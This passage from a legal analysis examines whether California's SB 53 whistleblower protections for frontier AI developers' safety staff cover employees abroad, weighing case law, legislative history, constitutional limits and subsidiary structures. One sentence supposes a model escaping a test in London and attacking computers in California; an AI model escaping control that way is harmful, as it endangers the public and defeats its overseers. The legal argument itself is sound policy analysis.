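One of the federal arguments would not work against SB 53. The Ninth Circuit gave weight to the fact that Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank expressly cover foreign conduct in some provisions but not in their bans on retaliation. SB 53 does not expressly cover foreign conduct anywhere, so a court could not draw the same contrast.

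The facts limit the ruling further. The Ninth Circuit's second reason for rejecting the state claims was that Daramola had not shown enough relevant conduct in California. It cited *Diamond Multimedia*, the share-price case, for the rule that courts should ask whether the conduct that creates liability occurred in the state. This suggests that more conduct in California could have changed the result. Daramola had supervisors in the United States, but his projects were in other states and he did not claim that anyone had punished him in California. The London researcher may be able to show that a manager in San Francisco arranged the dismissal. *Garvey* rejected that kind of argument under federal law, but the court in *Daramola* did not have to decide it under California law.

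### Is SB 53 like the federal laws?

A company could still ask a state court to borrow the idea of focus for SB 53. The comparison with Sarbanes-Oxley would help the company, because both laws protect employees who report to supervisors or federal authorities. SB 53's ban on retaliation is in the Labor Code, and the relief it names, an injunction, would usually concern the employee's job.

Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank pays rewards to people who give the SEC information that leads to successful enforcement, whether or not they are employees. The Ninth Circuit left open whether the two laws' bans on retaliation have the same focus, because Daramola had not argued the issue. An employee abroad could argue that SB 53 is also meant to get information to the government, since it protects reports to the Attorney General. But SB 53 offers no rewards and protects only employees, so the employer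 has the stronger argument on this point.

A recent case about section 1102.5 also supports the first step of the employers' view. The actress Blake Lively sued the studio behind the film *It Ends With Us* for harassment and retaliation. Greenberg Traurig's *Hollywood Production Dispute Highlights Reach of FEHA Retaliation Protections* (2026) explains that a federal court in New York rejected her claim under section 1102.5, which requires an employment relationship, because she was an independent contractor. SB 53 also requires an employment relationship.

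The employee's place of work may not be the only thing that matters, because the employer may be somewhere else. In Lively's case, the same court allowed a retaliation claim under the state's anti-discrimination law to continue because the defendants had allegedly directed a campaign against her from California, although much of the conduct she complained about took place in New Jersey. That law protects "any person" who opposes forbidden conduct, so the ruling does not carry over directly to a statute that protects employees. Still, the court distinguished where she worked from where the alleged retaliation came from.

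### Later decisions

Employees who work outside California have continued to lose, though the courts have not settled on a reason. Anthony Hill, a lawyer for Workday, a software company based in California, worked from his home in Maryland under a supervisor in New York. He sued for discrimination and retaliation, partly under section 1102.5. In *Hill v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed three factors for deciding whether the Labor Code applies to someone outside the state: the employer's citizenship, where the employee lives, and how much, if at all, the employee worked in California. Hill had spent one week in California on a business trip, and his claim failed.

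The judge also wrote that California courts had neither adopted nor rejected, for the Labor Code, the test they use for the state's anti-discrimination law. Under that test, courts consider both where the employee works and where the main events behind the claim took place. The judge used the test as a guide and held it against Hill that he had not identified who in California approved his treatment, or when. That omission would not have mattered if the place of work were the only factor.

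The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona read the Labor Code more strictly in *Civello v. Equinix Incorporated*. Melissa Civello, a cybersecurity engineer, worked from home in Arizona for Equinix, which is based in California. In dismissing her claims, the judge quoted *Cotter v. Lyft* (2014), a federal decision holding that the Labor Code gives no claim to residents of other states who never worked in California, even if the company makes every employment decision there. Under that rule, the London researcher would have no claim either. The judge did not need a rule that broad, though, because none of the supervisors and colleagues Civello named worked in California. *Cotter* also came six years before *Ward*, and *Ward* makes it hard to apply a single rule to the entire Labor Code.

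The most important later decision is *Saberin v. Alation*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in July 2026. Saberin worked remotely in Utah, and his California employer dismissed him after an arrest. He sued under two statutes that restrict how employers use arrest records, one of them a section of the Labor Code. He lost, as Daramola, Hill and Civello had, but the court considered where the people who decided to dismiss him were when they made the decision, even though it knew that he lived and worked in Utah. Mayer Brown's *Does California Employment Law Follow Workers Across State Lines?* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, warns that whistleblower laws may have a different reach from the statutes in that case.

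## The view that retaliation decided in California is enough

SB 53 forbids developers to punish covered employees for protected disclosures. If a manager in San Francisco decides to punish a researcher in London for such a disclosure, the researcher can argue that the forbidden act happened in California. On this argument, a court that applies SB 53 is regulating conduct in California, wherever the employee works.

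On this view, SB 53 would protect some staff abroad, but only from retaliation that a developer decides on in California. It would not protect an employee whom a manager in London dismisses without involving anyone in California.

### Unlawful in California, harmful elsewhere

The argument starts from *Diamond Multimedia*, the share-price case. The majority of the California Supreme Court reasoned that the law regulated market manipulation rather than the purchases it affected. A seller who lied in California to push up a share price broke the law even if nobody bought a share.

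The majority also reasoned that even if California had no interest in protecting investors in other states, it had an interest in deterring fraud within its borders that could hurt Californians too. The court compared this to the state's wrongful death law, which gives nonresidents a remedy to deter wrongful killings in California. The same reasoning fits SB 53. If the law didn't protect London staff, a San Francisco company could decide in California to punish them for their warnings, though it couldn't do the same to its California staff.

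This reasoning also deals with a constitutional objection. The US Constitution restricts a state's power to regulate commerce wholly outside its borders, but the majority saw no such problem in a law that applied only to manipulation in California.

One weakness of the comparison is that SB 53 has no equivalent of the securities statute's words "in this state", so a court would have to infer where the retaliation must happen.

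### A harassment claim from an oil tanker

*Campbell v. Arco Marine* raised a similar question in employment law. In 1989 Arco Marine, an oil shipping company based in Long Beach, California, hired Michelle Campbell, a Washington State resident, by telephone to serve food and clean on its tankers. She accused a second mate of sexual insults and abuse, all of it at sea except one tirade on shore in Washington. The captain decided to remove both from the ship, but he let the mate stay another week because the ship could not sail without a second mate. Campbell sued under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, the state's main law against discrimination and harassment at work.

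The trial judge thought the act protected only California residents. In *Campbell v. Arco Marine, Inc* (1996), the California Court of Appeal upheld the result on the narrower ground that the act did not cover nonresidents who both worked and were harassed outside the state. The court observed that no one at the Long Beach headquarters had "participated in or ratified the conduct", meaning approved it afterward. The captain had acted without asking headquarters, which had at most decided or approved how to discipline the mate for earlier outbursts. The court considered that insufficient.

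Because Campbell lost, the court did not have to decide whether participation by headquarters would have been enough. But it rejected her broader argument that the act covers everyone who works for a California company. The court reasoned that the act's wording does not distinguish nonresidents working outside California for a California company from those working outside it for a foreign company, so her reading would cover both, and the Legislature could not have meant that.

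The cases can be separated by where the decision was made. A French company that trains a large enough model may be a frontier developer under SB 53. If its managers in Paris dismiss a researcher in Paris, no part of the dismissal happens in California, but if managers in San Francisco dismiss the same researcher, part of it does.

Another reason the court read the discrimination law narrowly was that the Legislature had declared that it passed the law for the welfare of "the people of the State of California". Section 1107.1 has no such phrase, so an employer could not use this part of *Campbell* against the London researcher.

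### Workday's screening software

Judges have since used the court's remark about headquarters as a test, and in June 2026 some workers passed it, at least for now. Four job applicants claim that screening tools sold by Workday, the software company that Anthony Hill sued, discriminated against them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, a law firm's account of the ruling, that an earlier version of the state claims failed because the applicants had not connected the alleged discrimination to California. The applicants then alleged that Workday designed and controlled the tools at its California headquarters, and that the rejections came from there.

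Judge Rita Lin allowed those claims to continue. In her view, applying California law to wrongful conduct inside California is not extraterritorial, wherever the worker lives. HR Dive, a trade publication, quotes her as requiring "a nexus between California and the allegedly unlawful conduct".

The London researcher's argument is almost the same, but the ruling gives it limited support. The ruling concerns the discrimination law, and the court decided only that the applicants' allegations would be enough if they proved them.

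### Saberin v. Alation

In a case involving the Labor Code, which contains SB 53's whistleblower rules, a California appeals court asked where the employer had acted. Pejman Saberin, a software engineer, worked remotely from Utah for Alation, a data company headquartered in California. His supervisor worked from Washington State. In October 2023, police in Florida arrested Saberin as he returned from a vacation. His sister emailed the company that he had been in an accident and needed more time off. A colleague in Utah looking into the request found the arrest record.

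Alation fired Saberin after his release. Two executives made the decision while in Illinois, although one of them normally worked from home in California. A human resources employee in California gave some input and communicated the decision. The criminal case was dismissed in March 2024.

Lawyers and advisers describe the company's motive differently. Young (2026), in *Do California Employment Laws Apply to Out-of-State Workers?*, mentions Saberin's dishonesty and unapproved absence. Fliegel and Simons, in *California Court Answers the Question*, say the company acted on the arrest as well as the dishonesty. The difference mattered because Saberin's claims relied on section 432.7 of the Labor Code and section 12952 of the Government Code, which restrict how employers use arrests that did not lead to a conviction.

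An arbitrator ruled that neither statute covered him. A trial judge refused to overturn the ruling, and the Court of Appeal agreed with the judge on July 30, 2026.

Saberin lived and worked in Utah, but the court did not treat that as decisive. Following *Ward*, it looked at the text, purpose and history of each statute. According to Mayer Brown, it concluded that legislators had wanted both to protect workers in California and to regulate what employers do there. Because of the second aim, the statutes could cover a worker elsewhere if the employer's unlawful conduct had a sufficient connection to California. To apply this test, the court considered who had made the decision or taken a substantive part in it, and where they were.

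### Why Saberin still lost

Saberin lost because nobody had decided on the dismissal in California. Both executives were in Illinois when they made the decision, and the court gave no weight to one of them usually working in California. The company's California headquarters was not enough either, because the dismissal was not decided there.

The human resources employee was the remaining link to California, but the arbitrator had found that her input was not substantive, and the court accepted that finding. According to the law firm Holland & Hart's commentary, *Good News for California Employers with Out-of-State Remote Workers*, the court worried that the rule would be uncertain, and perhaps unworkable, if any minor input from California could trigger the state's law. Communicating the decision from California did not count, because the unlawful conduct was the decision itself.

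That last point hurt Saberin but would help the London researcher. If delivering the news from California is not enough to bring a dismissal under California law, a company should not be able to escape SB 53 just by having its London human resources office send the letter.

Employers' advisers noticed that the court's reasoning favored employers less than the result did. Fliegel and Simons recommend caution because the court did not rely only on the fact that Saberin lived in Utah. Young warns California employers not to assume that the arrest-record laws never apply to staff outside the state.

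The ruling has limits as a precedent for SB 53. The court would have reached the same result if it had held that the statutes never protect workers in other states, so a later court could treat its statements about decisions made in California as unnecessary to the result and decline to follow them. The arrest-record statutes also restrict what an employer may consider when it makes a decision, so it made sense to place the violation where the decision was made. Retaliation is broader and might include both the decision to dismiss someone and the loss of the job.

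Even so, *Saberin* is a better guide to SB 53 than the pay cases are, because section 432.7 and section 1107.1 both prohibit employers from acting against a worker for a particular reason.

### The objection from the Oracle case

The main objection comes from *Sullivan v. Oracle*, where the California Supreme Court held that Oracle's decision at its California headquarters not to pay overtime did not bring work in other states under California law. An employer would argue that the London researcher's claim fails for the same reason as the Oracle instructors' claim.

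The researcher's reply is that the violation in *Sullivan* was the failure to pay, whereas under SB 53 it is the retaliation itself.

The employer has a good argument that retaliation is complete only when the job ends, and the job ends in London. If a manager in San Francisco decides to dismiss the researcher but reverses the decision the next day, the researcher has lost nothing. *Saberin* favors the researcher here, since the court treated the decision as the unlawful conduct. But the court was choosing between a decision in Illinois and a message from California, and it did not have to consider whether losing a job in Utah was part of the violation.

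SB 53's awkward wording gives the researcher another argument, because the ban covers making a rule against reporting as well as enforcing one. If executives in San Francisco adopt a policy of dismissing anyone who contacts the Attorney General, the company may have broken the law before it punishes anyone. The overtime law in *Sullivan* had nothing like this. But the argument works best for a written policy, and a manager who wants to get rid of one researcher is unlikely to write one.

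Employers can also cite *Wood v. IGATE Technologies, Inc*, which is closer on its facts. Barbara Wood, a sales director who worked in Georgia for iGATE Technologies, said the company fired her in 2014 for demanding a commission it had promised her. She sued under section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which forbids employers to retaliate against people who complain about unpaid wages. In 2016 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let her contract claims go to trial but rejected the retaliation claim because she had worked only in Georgia.

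This shows that a judge can treat a retaliation law like a wage law and look only at where the employee worked. But the judge took the test from *Tidewater*, a case about overtime, and did not discuss where iGATE had decided to fire Wood. Wood responded to the company's argument by saying that her contract chose California law, not that the company had acted in California. The ruling also came four years before *Ward* required courts to examine each statute separately.

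### Why federal courts ignore the place of the decision

The federal whistleblower laws would probably not protect the researcher just because the company decided in San Francisco to retaliate. The Morgan Stanley employee in *Garvey* alleged that the retaliation against him was orchestrated from the United States, and that did not help him.

The courts differ because they ask different questions. Federal judges ask what a law focuses on. For the ban on retaliation in Sarbanes-Oxley, that is the employment relationship, and a relationship based in Hong Kong stays there no matter who ends it. In *Diamond Multimedia*, the California Supreme Court asked where the company had committed the act that made it liable. A court applying SB 53 would look to London, where the employee works, under the federal test, but could look to San Francisco, where the company decided to retaliate, under *Diamond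 Multimedia*.

Federal law on this question was not always settled. Tayo Daramola, the Oracle project manager in Montreal, relied on an earlier Labor Department decision, *Blanchard v. Exelis* (2017). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the comparison because the department's review board had since disavowed that decision's analysis of how far the law applies abroad.

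A California court might still prefer the federal approach for an employee abroad, because an injunction returning the researcher to a job in London would affect a British workplace more directly than an award of money would. The researcher could reply that the order would bind a company in San Francisco and require it to reverse its own decision. I think the researcher has the better argument under California precedent, but no court has tested it on a whistleblower outside the United States.

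### One dismissal, decided in three places

The researcher's case changes with the place of the decision, even if the warning, the job and the dismissal letter stay the same.

In the scenario most favorable to the researcher, the manager who received the warning decides in San Francisco to end the researcher's employment and tells the London office, where human resources staff send the letter a week later. The decision was made in California, and under *Saberin* the letter from London only communicates it. The company would have to persuade the court that SB 53 protects only people who work in California, or that the violation took place where the job ended.

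If the head of the London office dismisses the researcher and tells San Francisco afterward, the researcher probably loses, as Saberin did, unless someone in California took a real part in the decision. If a San Francisco manager complained about the warning and asked for the researcher's removal, that looks like substantive participation. If a payroll employee there only closed the researcher's account, it does not. Approval is harder to classify. An executive in California who reviews the case and signs off on the dismissal may have ratified it in the sense the court used in *Campbell*, but a routine signature on a list of departures may be no more substantial than the input in *Saberin*.

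If the San Francisco manager makes the decision at a conference in Tokyo and emails London, the case resembles that of Alation's executive in Illinois. The researcher would probably lose unless colleagues in California had helped make the decision. That result is hard to defend, because the manager has the same authority in Tokyo as in San Francisco, and the researcher has no way of knowing where the manager was that day. Conversely, if the head of the London office decided on the dismissal during a visit to San Francisco, the researcher might gain the protection of a California law because of a business trip.

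A court could avoid these accidents by looking at where the decision-maker normally works, or at the office from which the company directs its staff. That would go further than *Saberin*, which gave the executive's usual workplace no weight, but *Saberin* concerned a different statute, and *Ward* allows the answer to differ between statutes.

### Could a company move the meeting?

If physical presence decides the matter, a company could try to avoid SB 53 by flying its executives to Nevada and dismissing the researcher from there. *Saberin* seems to allow this if read literally. But the court did not have to consider an employer that had moved the decision on purpose, and I expect a judge would be less patient with one.

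The tactic would also be difficult to carry out, because companies seldom make such a decision in a single meeting. Someone raises the problem, someone reviews the researcher's record, a lawyer assesses the risk and a senior person agrees. If people in California do the substantive work, holding the last conversation in Nevada may not change much, and their messages would show who did what.

SB 53's standard of proof also helps the whistleblower, who need only show that the warning contributed to the dismissal. Evidence that the San Francisco manager was angry about the warning and pressed for action would help prove the motive and would also place part of the retaliation in California. The company would find it awkward to explain a trip arranged to avoid California law when it had to justify the dismissal.

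A company might also punish the researcher before dismissing them, by withdrawing access to a model, taking them off a project or lowering their performance rating. If managers in San Francisco control the project, they would probably take these steps there, and each step could be a separate act of retaliation.

Mayer Brown advises employers to document where staff work and where key employment decisions are made. Such records could protect a company whose London managers decide independently. In this case, they would help only if the company kept everyone in California out of the decision, including the manager who received the warning.

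## The view that the statute protects a developer's safety staff everywhere

On the broadest reading, SB 53 bans a frontier developer from retaliating against any employee whose job makes them a covered employee, wherever the employee works and wherever the developer decided on the punishment. The London researcher would have a claim even if the head of the London office ordered the dismissal and nobody in California knew about it.

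No court has ruled on this reading, and no lawyer or scholar is known to have defended it in print. The Institute for Law & AI reads the act as protecting only employees whose contracts are under California law. The argument for worldwide coverage therefore has to rest on the act's text and legislative history.

### A danger that does not stay where it starts

The Legislature limited SB 53's protections by job and by type of worker, but not by place. An employee abroad can argue that legislators who chose the exclusions this carefully would have mentioned foreign staff if they had wanted to exclude them.

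A stronger argument is that the act concerns catastrophes, which can harm California even if they begin abroad. A model that escaped from a test in London could attack computers in California the same day, and thieves who copied its weights from a British server could run it anywhere. By contrast, the 1914 accident in Alaska injured Oscar Anderson and nobody in California, and unpaid overtime hurts the person who worked it. Under *Ward*, the connection to California that matters for wage statements is the place of work, but for a law about catastrophes it could be the danger to California.

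The employee can also rely on the act's purpose. The California Legislature declared in its findings that whistleblower protections are "key instruments to increase transparency", and the Institute describes them as a way of enforcing the act's transparency requirements. Some of those requirements already apply to models abroad. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services has no exception for incidents abroad. A large frontier developer must also send that office regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. If the company did an assessment in London, its staff there may be best placed to know whether the summary is honest.

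A narrow reading would also give AI companies an incentive to send their most troubling safety tests to an office where they could dismiss anyone who complained. The court in *Sullivan* worried about the reverse incentive, for employers to bring in cheaper workers.

Some of the legislative papers describe the danger as worldwide. In April 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that dangerous practices in the AI industry could affect "millions, if not billions, of people", and California has only about 39 million. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the summary written for the Senate's last vote on the bill, repeats that sentence. It also includes a statement from Senator Wiener's office, quoting a state working group on risks with "far-reaching consequences for the state and beyond".

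These passages show that legislators were thinking about victims outside California, but not that they were thinking about employees there. The Senate committee came closest when it explained that the state needs insiders because most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these models without them. That reason applies as much to an insider in London as to one in San Francisco.

### What a California court may infer

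This argument would probably fail at the first step under federal law, because the worldwide reach of a danger is not an unmistakable instruction from Congress that a statute applies abroad. California's rule, from Anderson's case, instead lets a court infer a wider reach from an act's language, purpose, subject matter or history.

Dodge (2020) explains in *Presumptions Against Extraterritoriality in State Law* that the federal presumption against extraterritoriality does not apply to state statutes, because state law determines how far they reach. Dodge counted twenty states with their own presumptions, some of which differ from the federal one, and nearly as many that had rejected any such presumption.

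It is hard to say how much easier the California rule is to satisfy, because the California Supreme Court has rarely had to rely on inference alone to find that a statute satisfied it. The court stated the rule in Anderson's case and again in *Sullivan*, and both times found nothing in the statute to support such an inference.

In *Saberin*, the recent case on arrest records, Mayer Brown reports that the court took the laws to be aimed at workers and employers' conduct in California, even though protecting workers from the misuse of arrest records is not an aim limited to one state. A judge could likewise read "the public health or safety" in SB 53 as the health and safety of Californians.

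Even on that reading, the employee has a better argument than Saberin did, because a model tested in London might endanger Californians and Saberin's arrest in Florida did not. But the employee still has to show that the Legislature meant to regulate British jobs in order to get the information. California could want warnings from London and still expect the United Kingdom to protect the people who give them.

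Section 5 of the act requires courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". An employee would argue that courts should therefore resolve any doubt in favor of the reading that brings the state more warnings. Such a clause helps most when a court must choose between two meanings of a word, for example when deciding which jobs make someone a covered employee, and less when the statute doesn't address the question. California's anti-discrimination law contains a similar clause, yet Michelle Campbell, who sued under that law over harassment on an oil tanker, lost.

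### Signs that legislators had California in mind

Employers can support a narrower reading by quoting SB 53's opening findings, which describe California's lead in AI and the technology's benefits for "Californians and the California economy". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because those findings concern AI's benefits, while the findings on risk refer to "the public" and "public authorities" without naming the state.

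The clause on county courts also gives employers only weak support for arguing that the Legislature expected violations to happen inside California. Section 1107.1(h) lets a covered employee ask for an early injunction in the superior court of any county where the violation allegedly occurred, or where "the person resides or transacts business". The next sentence requires the employee to serve notice on "the person", so the phrase must mean the party being sued. The London researcher could therefore file in San Francisco, where the company does business, even if the violation occurred outside California. The Legislature also took the wording almost unchanged from section 1102.61, which covers injunctions under the general whistleblower statute, so the clause is poor evidence of what it thought about AI companies.

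The act's treatment of other laws is a more telling sign that it was not meant to apply abroad. Section 5 provides that SB 53 gives way to federal law that preempts it and to conflicting terms in a developer's contracts with the federal government. The act also overrides recent city and county rules on the same subject. The drafters evidently considered conflicts with federal and local law, but they wrote nothing about foreign law. If they had meant to regulate dismissals in London, Paris and Tokyo, they would probably have addressed what a company should do when the law there requires something different.

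The cost estimates are consistent with this. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for its work under the whole act, and that the Labor Commissioner's costs of enforcing the whistleblower rules were "unknown". The estimates include nothing for investigating workplaces in other countries. Budget papers rarely settle what a statute means, though, and an employee could reply that most of the evidence would be in California.

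### What the record of the bill contains

The many changes to the whistleblower section during 2025 concerned which jobs and types of worker it covered. In April it covered every employee of a developer that had trained a model using at least $100 million worth of computing. By July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it also protected outside organizations that helped a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk, along with their employees. By September it protected only "covered employees."

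Both sides can use this history. The employee can argue that the Legislature repeatedly narrowed the section but never limited it by geography. The company can argue that each late change reduced the number of people protected, so the final version is unlikely to cover the whole world without saying so. In its September analysis, the committee called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach", which does not fit well with a law that governs employment in every country.

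Neither that analysis nor the Senate Judiciary Committee's mentions staff outside California. A lawyer would also want to check the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis, since the privacy committee left the detailed review of the whistleblower rules to that committee.

The bill's opponents were not worried about foreign staff either, judging by the objections that the privacy committee quoted. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations complained that SB 53 would rewrite whistleblower law "for just one industry" and that "catastrophic risk" was too subjective a standard. They would have had good reason to object if they had thought the bill also governed their members' offices abroad, so their silence suggests that they didn't read it that way, though they could have been wrong.

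SB 1047, the broader AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, adds little support for this view. In a one-sentence summary of the bill's whistleblower rules, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that employees could report noncompliance to the Labor Commissioner or the Attorney General, but didn't mention where those employees might work. In his veto message, Newsom rejected the idea that California has no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. That shows some ambition beyond the state's borders, but he was explaining his veto of a different bill.

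More evidence of what legislators intended may be hard to find. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, from the San Francisco Public Press, reports that Wiener could not recall the reasons for the late amendments when asked soon after the bill passed, and that a spokesperson declined to name the people involved. When the newspaper requested records, the Senate Rules Committee supplied only letters sent to other committees.

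### Laws that state their own reach

When California's Legislature wants to regulate work outside the state, it can say so, and it has done so more than once. The oldest example is workers' compensation, which it extended beyond the state soon after Anderson's accident. Section 3600.5 of the Labor Code now covers employees hired or regularly employed in California who are injured elsewhere.

Section 16600.5 of the Business and Professions Code is more recent and broader. California has long refused to enforce most non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival. Since January 2024, section 16600.5 has made such agreements unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed". It also forbids employers from trying to enforce them, even if the job was outside California. The Legislature passed SB 53 less than two years later and included no similar provision.

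Courts disagree about when to apply section 16600.5, California's non-compete statute, even though it expressly covers jobs elsewhere. Mayer Brown describes two cases. In *DraftKings v. Hermalyn* (2024), a federal appeals court applied Massachusetts law to a former employee who had moved to California, because Massachusetts had a much greater interest in the job. In *BioSkryb Genomics v. Aclarity Genomics* (2026), a North Carolina court applied section 16600.5 to an employee who worked in North Carolina. The contract chose California law, and both the company and the employee had business ties to California. An employee who can only infer that a statute covers jobs elsewhere should expect more difficulty.

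The best-known American example is a federal case, *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil* (1991). Ali Boureslan, an American citizen born in Lebanon, sued the oil company Aramco under Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work, saying that it had harassed and dismissed him in Saudi Arabia because of his race, religion and national origin. The US Supreme Court held that Title VII did not protect Americans working abroad for American companies, partly because Congress had provided no suitable means of enforcing the law overseas, including rules on which court would hear such a case. Congress amended Title VII that November to protect them.

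The amendment shows what legislators have to decide when they write a law that applies abroad. Congress covered American citizens working in other countries, but not foreigners. It included foreign companies that an American employer controls, and it excused employers from complying where that would break the law of the country in which the employee works. SB 53 has no rules on any of these points. Under the worldwide reading, a court would have to make its own rules or do without them, and judges usually leave such choices to legislators.

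An employee can fairly object that *Arabian American Oil* applied the stricter federal presumption, but California courts also draw conclusions from how the Legislature has written other laws. In *Sullivan*, the contrast between the workers' compensation and overtime laws helped the instructors because they were claiming for work inside the state, where California law normally applies. For work outside the state, California law is presumed not to apply, so the lack of words extending the statute there counts against the employee.

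### How far the Constitution would let California go

If a court did find that the Legislature wanted worldwide coverage, it would have to decide whether the US Constitution allows it. In *Quong Ham Wah Co. v. Industrial Accident Commission* (1920), a later dispute over the compensation law, the California Supreme Court first annulled an award because the law favored California's own citizens over those of other states. Lennon explains that the court then set that judgment aside and reheard the case, partly to consider how far a state's employment laws may apply elsewhere. The award survived, as did the one to Juan Palma, the foreign cannery worker hired in San Francisco harbor.

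In upholding Palma's award, the US Supreme Court reasoned that workers like him came back to California after the season, and that an injured worker who could not claim there might have no remedy and need public support. The London researcher will not come back, so the state would have to base its interest on the company's presence in California and the danger from the model.

#### Due process

The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process limits when a state may apply its law to a dispute. Under *Allstate v. Hague* (1981), the state must have contacts with the dispute that give it a real interest, so that applying its law is neither arbitrary nor fundamentally unfair. This test is fairly easy to pass. In *Hague*, Minnesota could apply its insurance law to a Wisconsin man who died in Wisconsin, partly because he had worked in Minnesota and the insurer did business there.

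Some cases fail this test. In *Home Insurance v. Dick* (1930), the Court held that Texas could not use its statute to override a term in an insurance policy issued in Mexico for a boat in Mexican waters. In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), it held that Kansas could not apply its law to thousands of gas leases that had no connection to Kansas.

A San Francisco company would find it hard to claim surprise if California law governed how it treated its safety staff, even in London. The worldwide reading is harder to defend for a developer with no office in California. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example of a frontier model. If such a company trained a model above SB 53's threshold, a California judge would decide, under the worldwide reading, whether it could dismiss an engineer in China.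 The possibility of the model harming Californians may not be enough of a contact with the state.

#### Commerce after the pork case

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states and with foreign nations, and courts infer that states may not interfere with it too much. For decades, companies argued that a state law was invalid if its practical effect was to control business elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected that argument as a general rule. The case concerned a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped pens. Most of the farms were in other states, so the ban affected how farmers there raised pigs. The Court observed that many state laws affect conduct elsewhere and said its main concern is laws that discriminate against outsiders to protect local business.

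*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) helps the employee, because SB 53 imposes the same duties on companies wherever they are based. But the pork law regulated sales in California, and a farmer could avoid it by selling elsewhere. A rule about dismissals in London would apply even if nothing were sold or decided in California. The Court also did not overrule *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), which struck down an Illinois law on corporate takeovers. It described that law as directly regulating transactions outside the state by people with no connection to it. This leaves room to apply SB 53 to a San Francisco company's staff abroad, but makes it risky to apply the act to a foreign company with no ties to California.

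The pork case was also mainly about trade among the states. When foreign commerce is at stake, courts also consider whether the state's action would prevent the federal government from speaking with one voice to other countries. The Supreme Court set out that test in *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), a case about a local tax on Japanese shipping containers. A ban on punishing people who warn of disasters would rarely cause diplomatic problems with Britain, but an order requiring a Chinese company to reinstate an engineer in China might cause problems with the Chinese government.

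If these limits made an application of SB 53 unconstitutional, the act's severability clause would mean a court could strike out that application and leave the rest in force. But courts prefer to read a statute in a way that avoids the constitutional problem, which is another reason to require some link between the retaliation and California.

A supporter of the broad reading could fall back on a narrower one, that SB 53 protects all the safety staff of developers based in California, wherever they work. This reading would probably be constitutional, but the act doesn't mention a developer's headquarters, and the courts in *Sullivan* and *Campbell* both refused to extend state law to work elsewhere just because the employer was based in California. A judge who wanted to protect the London researcher would find it easier to rely on the San Francisco manager's decision, and to cite the act's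 purpose as a reason why that decision is enough for the act to apply.

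## Whether employees of a foreign subsidiary are protected against a frontier developer

Even if a court accepts that SB 53 can protect a researcher who works in London, the developer still has a defense if another company employs the researcher. AI companies usually operate as groups, and the company that trains the models may not be the one that employs staff abroad. SB 53 puts its duties on the frontier developer. A San Francisco parent could therefore argue that it never employed the researcher, and its British subsidiary could argue that it never trained a model.

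A researcher in the London offices of Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic would need to check the employment contract and payslips to see which company in the group is the employer, because the brand name doesn't identify it. Google DeepMind's London laboratory began as DeepMind Technologies Limited, a British company that Google bought in 2014. It is harder to find out which company trained a model, and the evidence might emerge only in a lawsuit.

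### Which company is the frontier developer?

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a "person" who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Two companies in a group could both qualify if they trained a model together. A subsidiary that only tests its parent's model does not qualify. One that fine-tunes the model probably doesn't either, because it has used only a small part of the computing power itself, although a lawyer could argue that the original training run counts toward the total.

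The act also defines "affiliate", broadly enough to include a parent, a subsidiary and a sister company under the same owner, but it uses the word only in the revenue test for large frontier developers. The company's best argument from the text is that the Legislature included affiliates in that test but did not extend the ban on retaliation to them.

SB 53 does not name subsidiaries. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act had a similar gap until 2010. Companies accused of retaliation under the Act had often argued that it did not bind their subsidiaries, so Congress added the words "any subsidiary or affiliate" to cover companies included in the parent's consolidated accounts. The D.C. Circuit's *Christopher Garvey v. Administrative Review Board, United States Department of Labor* (2022), the Morgan Stanley case, gives this history. Garvey still lost, because naming subsidiaries did not extend the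 law to jobs abroad.

### Whose employee is a "covered employee"?

The definition of "covered employee" helps the researcher more. It requires the employee to have certain safety responsibilities but does not say "an employee of the frontier developer", so someone on a subsidiary's payroll can fit its wording.

The company can reply that other parts of the act assume the developer is the employer. A developer must notify "all covered employees" of their rights, and if that phrase had no limit, OpenAI would have to notify xAI's safety staff. The clause on temporary injunctions leaves a developer free to discipline or terminate a covered employee for unrelated conduct, which makes sense only if the developer has that power.

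These provisions require some link between the developer and the employee, but it need not be a contract. A court could read the phrase to mean employees who do safety work on the developer's models, whichever company in the group pays them. A parent can normally arrange for its subsidiary's staff to receive a notice, and can often get them dismissed.

The alternative reading would also leave out people who work in California. If a French developer employed a safety team in San Francisco through a Californian subsidiary, the team would have no protection under section 1107.1. A company based in San Francisco could remove its safety team's protection by moving the team into a separate company in the same building. The act's instruction to construe it liberally also helps more here than on geography, because this dispute is about a term the act uses.

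A serious objection to this reading is that the Legislature removed contractors from the bill, along with the outside organizations that an earlier version protected. A company could argue that its British subsidiary is one more separate business supplying safety work to the developer, and that the Legislature deliberately left out the people who work for such businesses. The researcher can answer that an outside evaluator can take other clients and refuse the developer's instructions, while a subsidiary belongs to the group and usually can't. That seems the better view, but the text doesn't draw this distinction, and a cautious judge might not want to add it.

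### When the parent itself retaliates

If the San Francisco manager told the British subsidiary to dismiss the researcher, the researcher can argue that the parent broke the law by its own act, because it is a frontier developer with a duty not to retaliate against covered employees and it arranged for one of them to lose a job. The researcher can make this argument while accepting that the two companies are separate.

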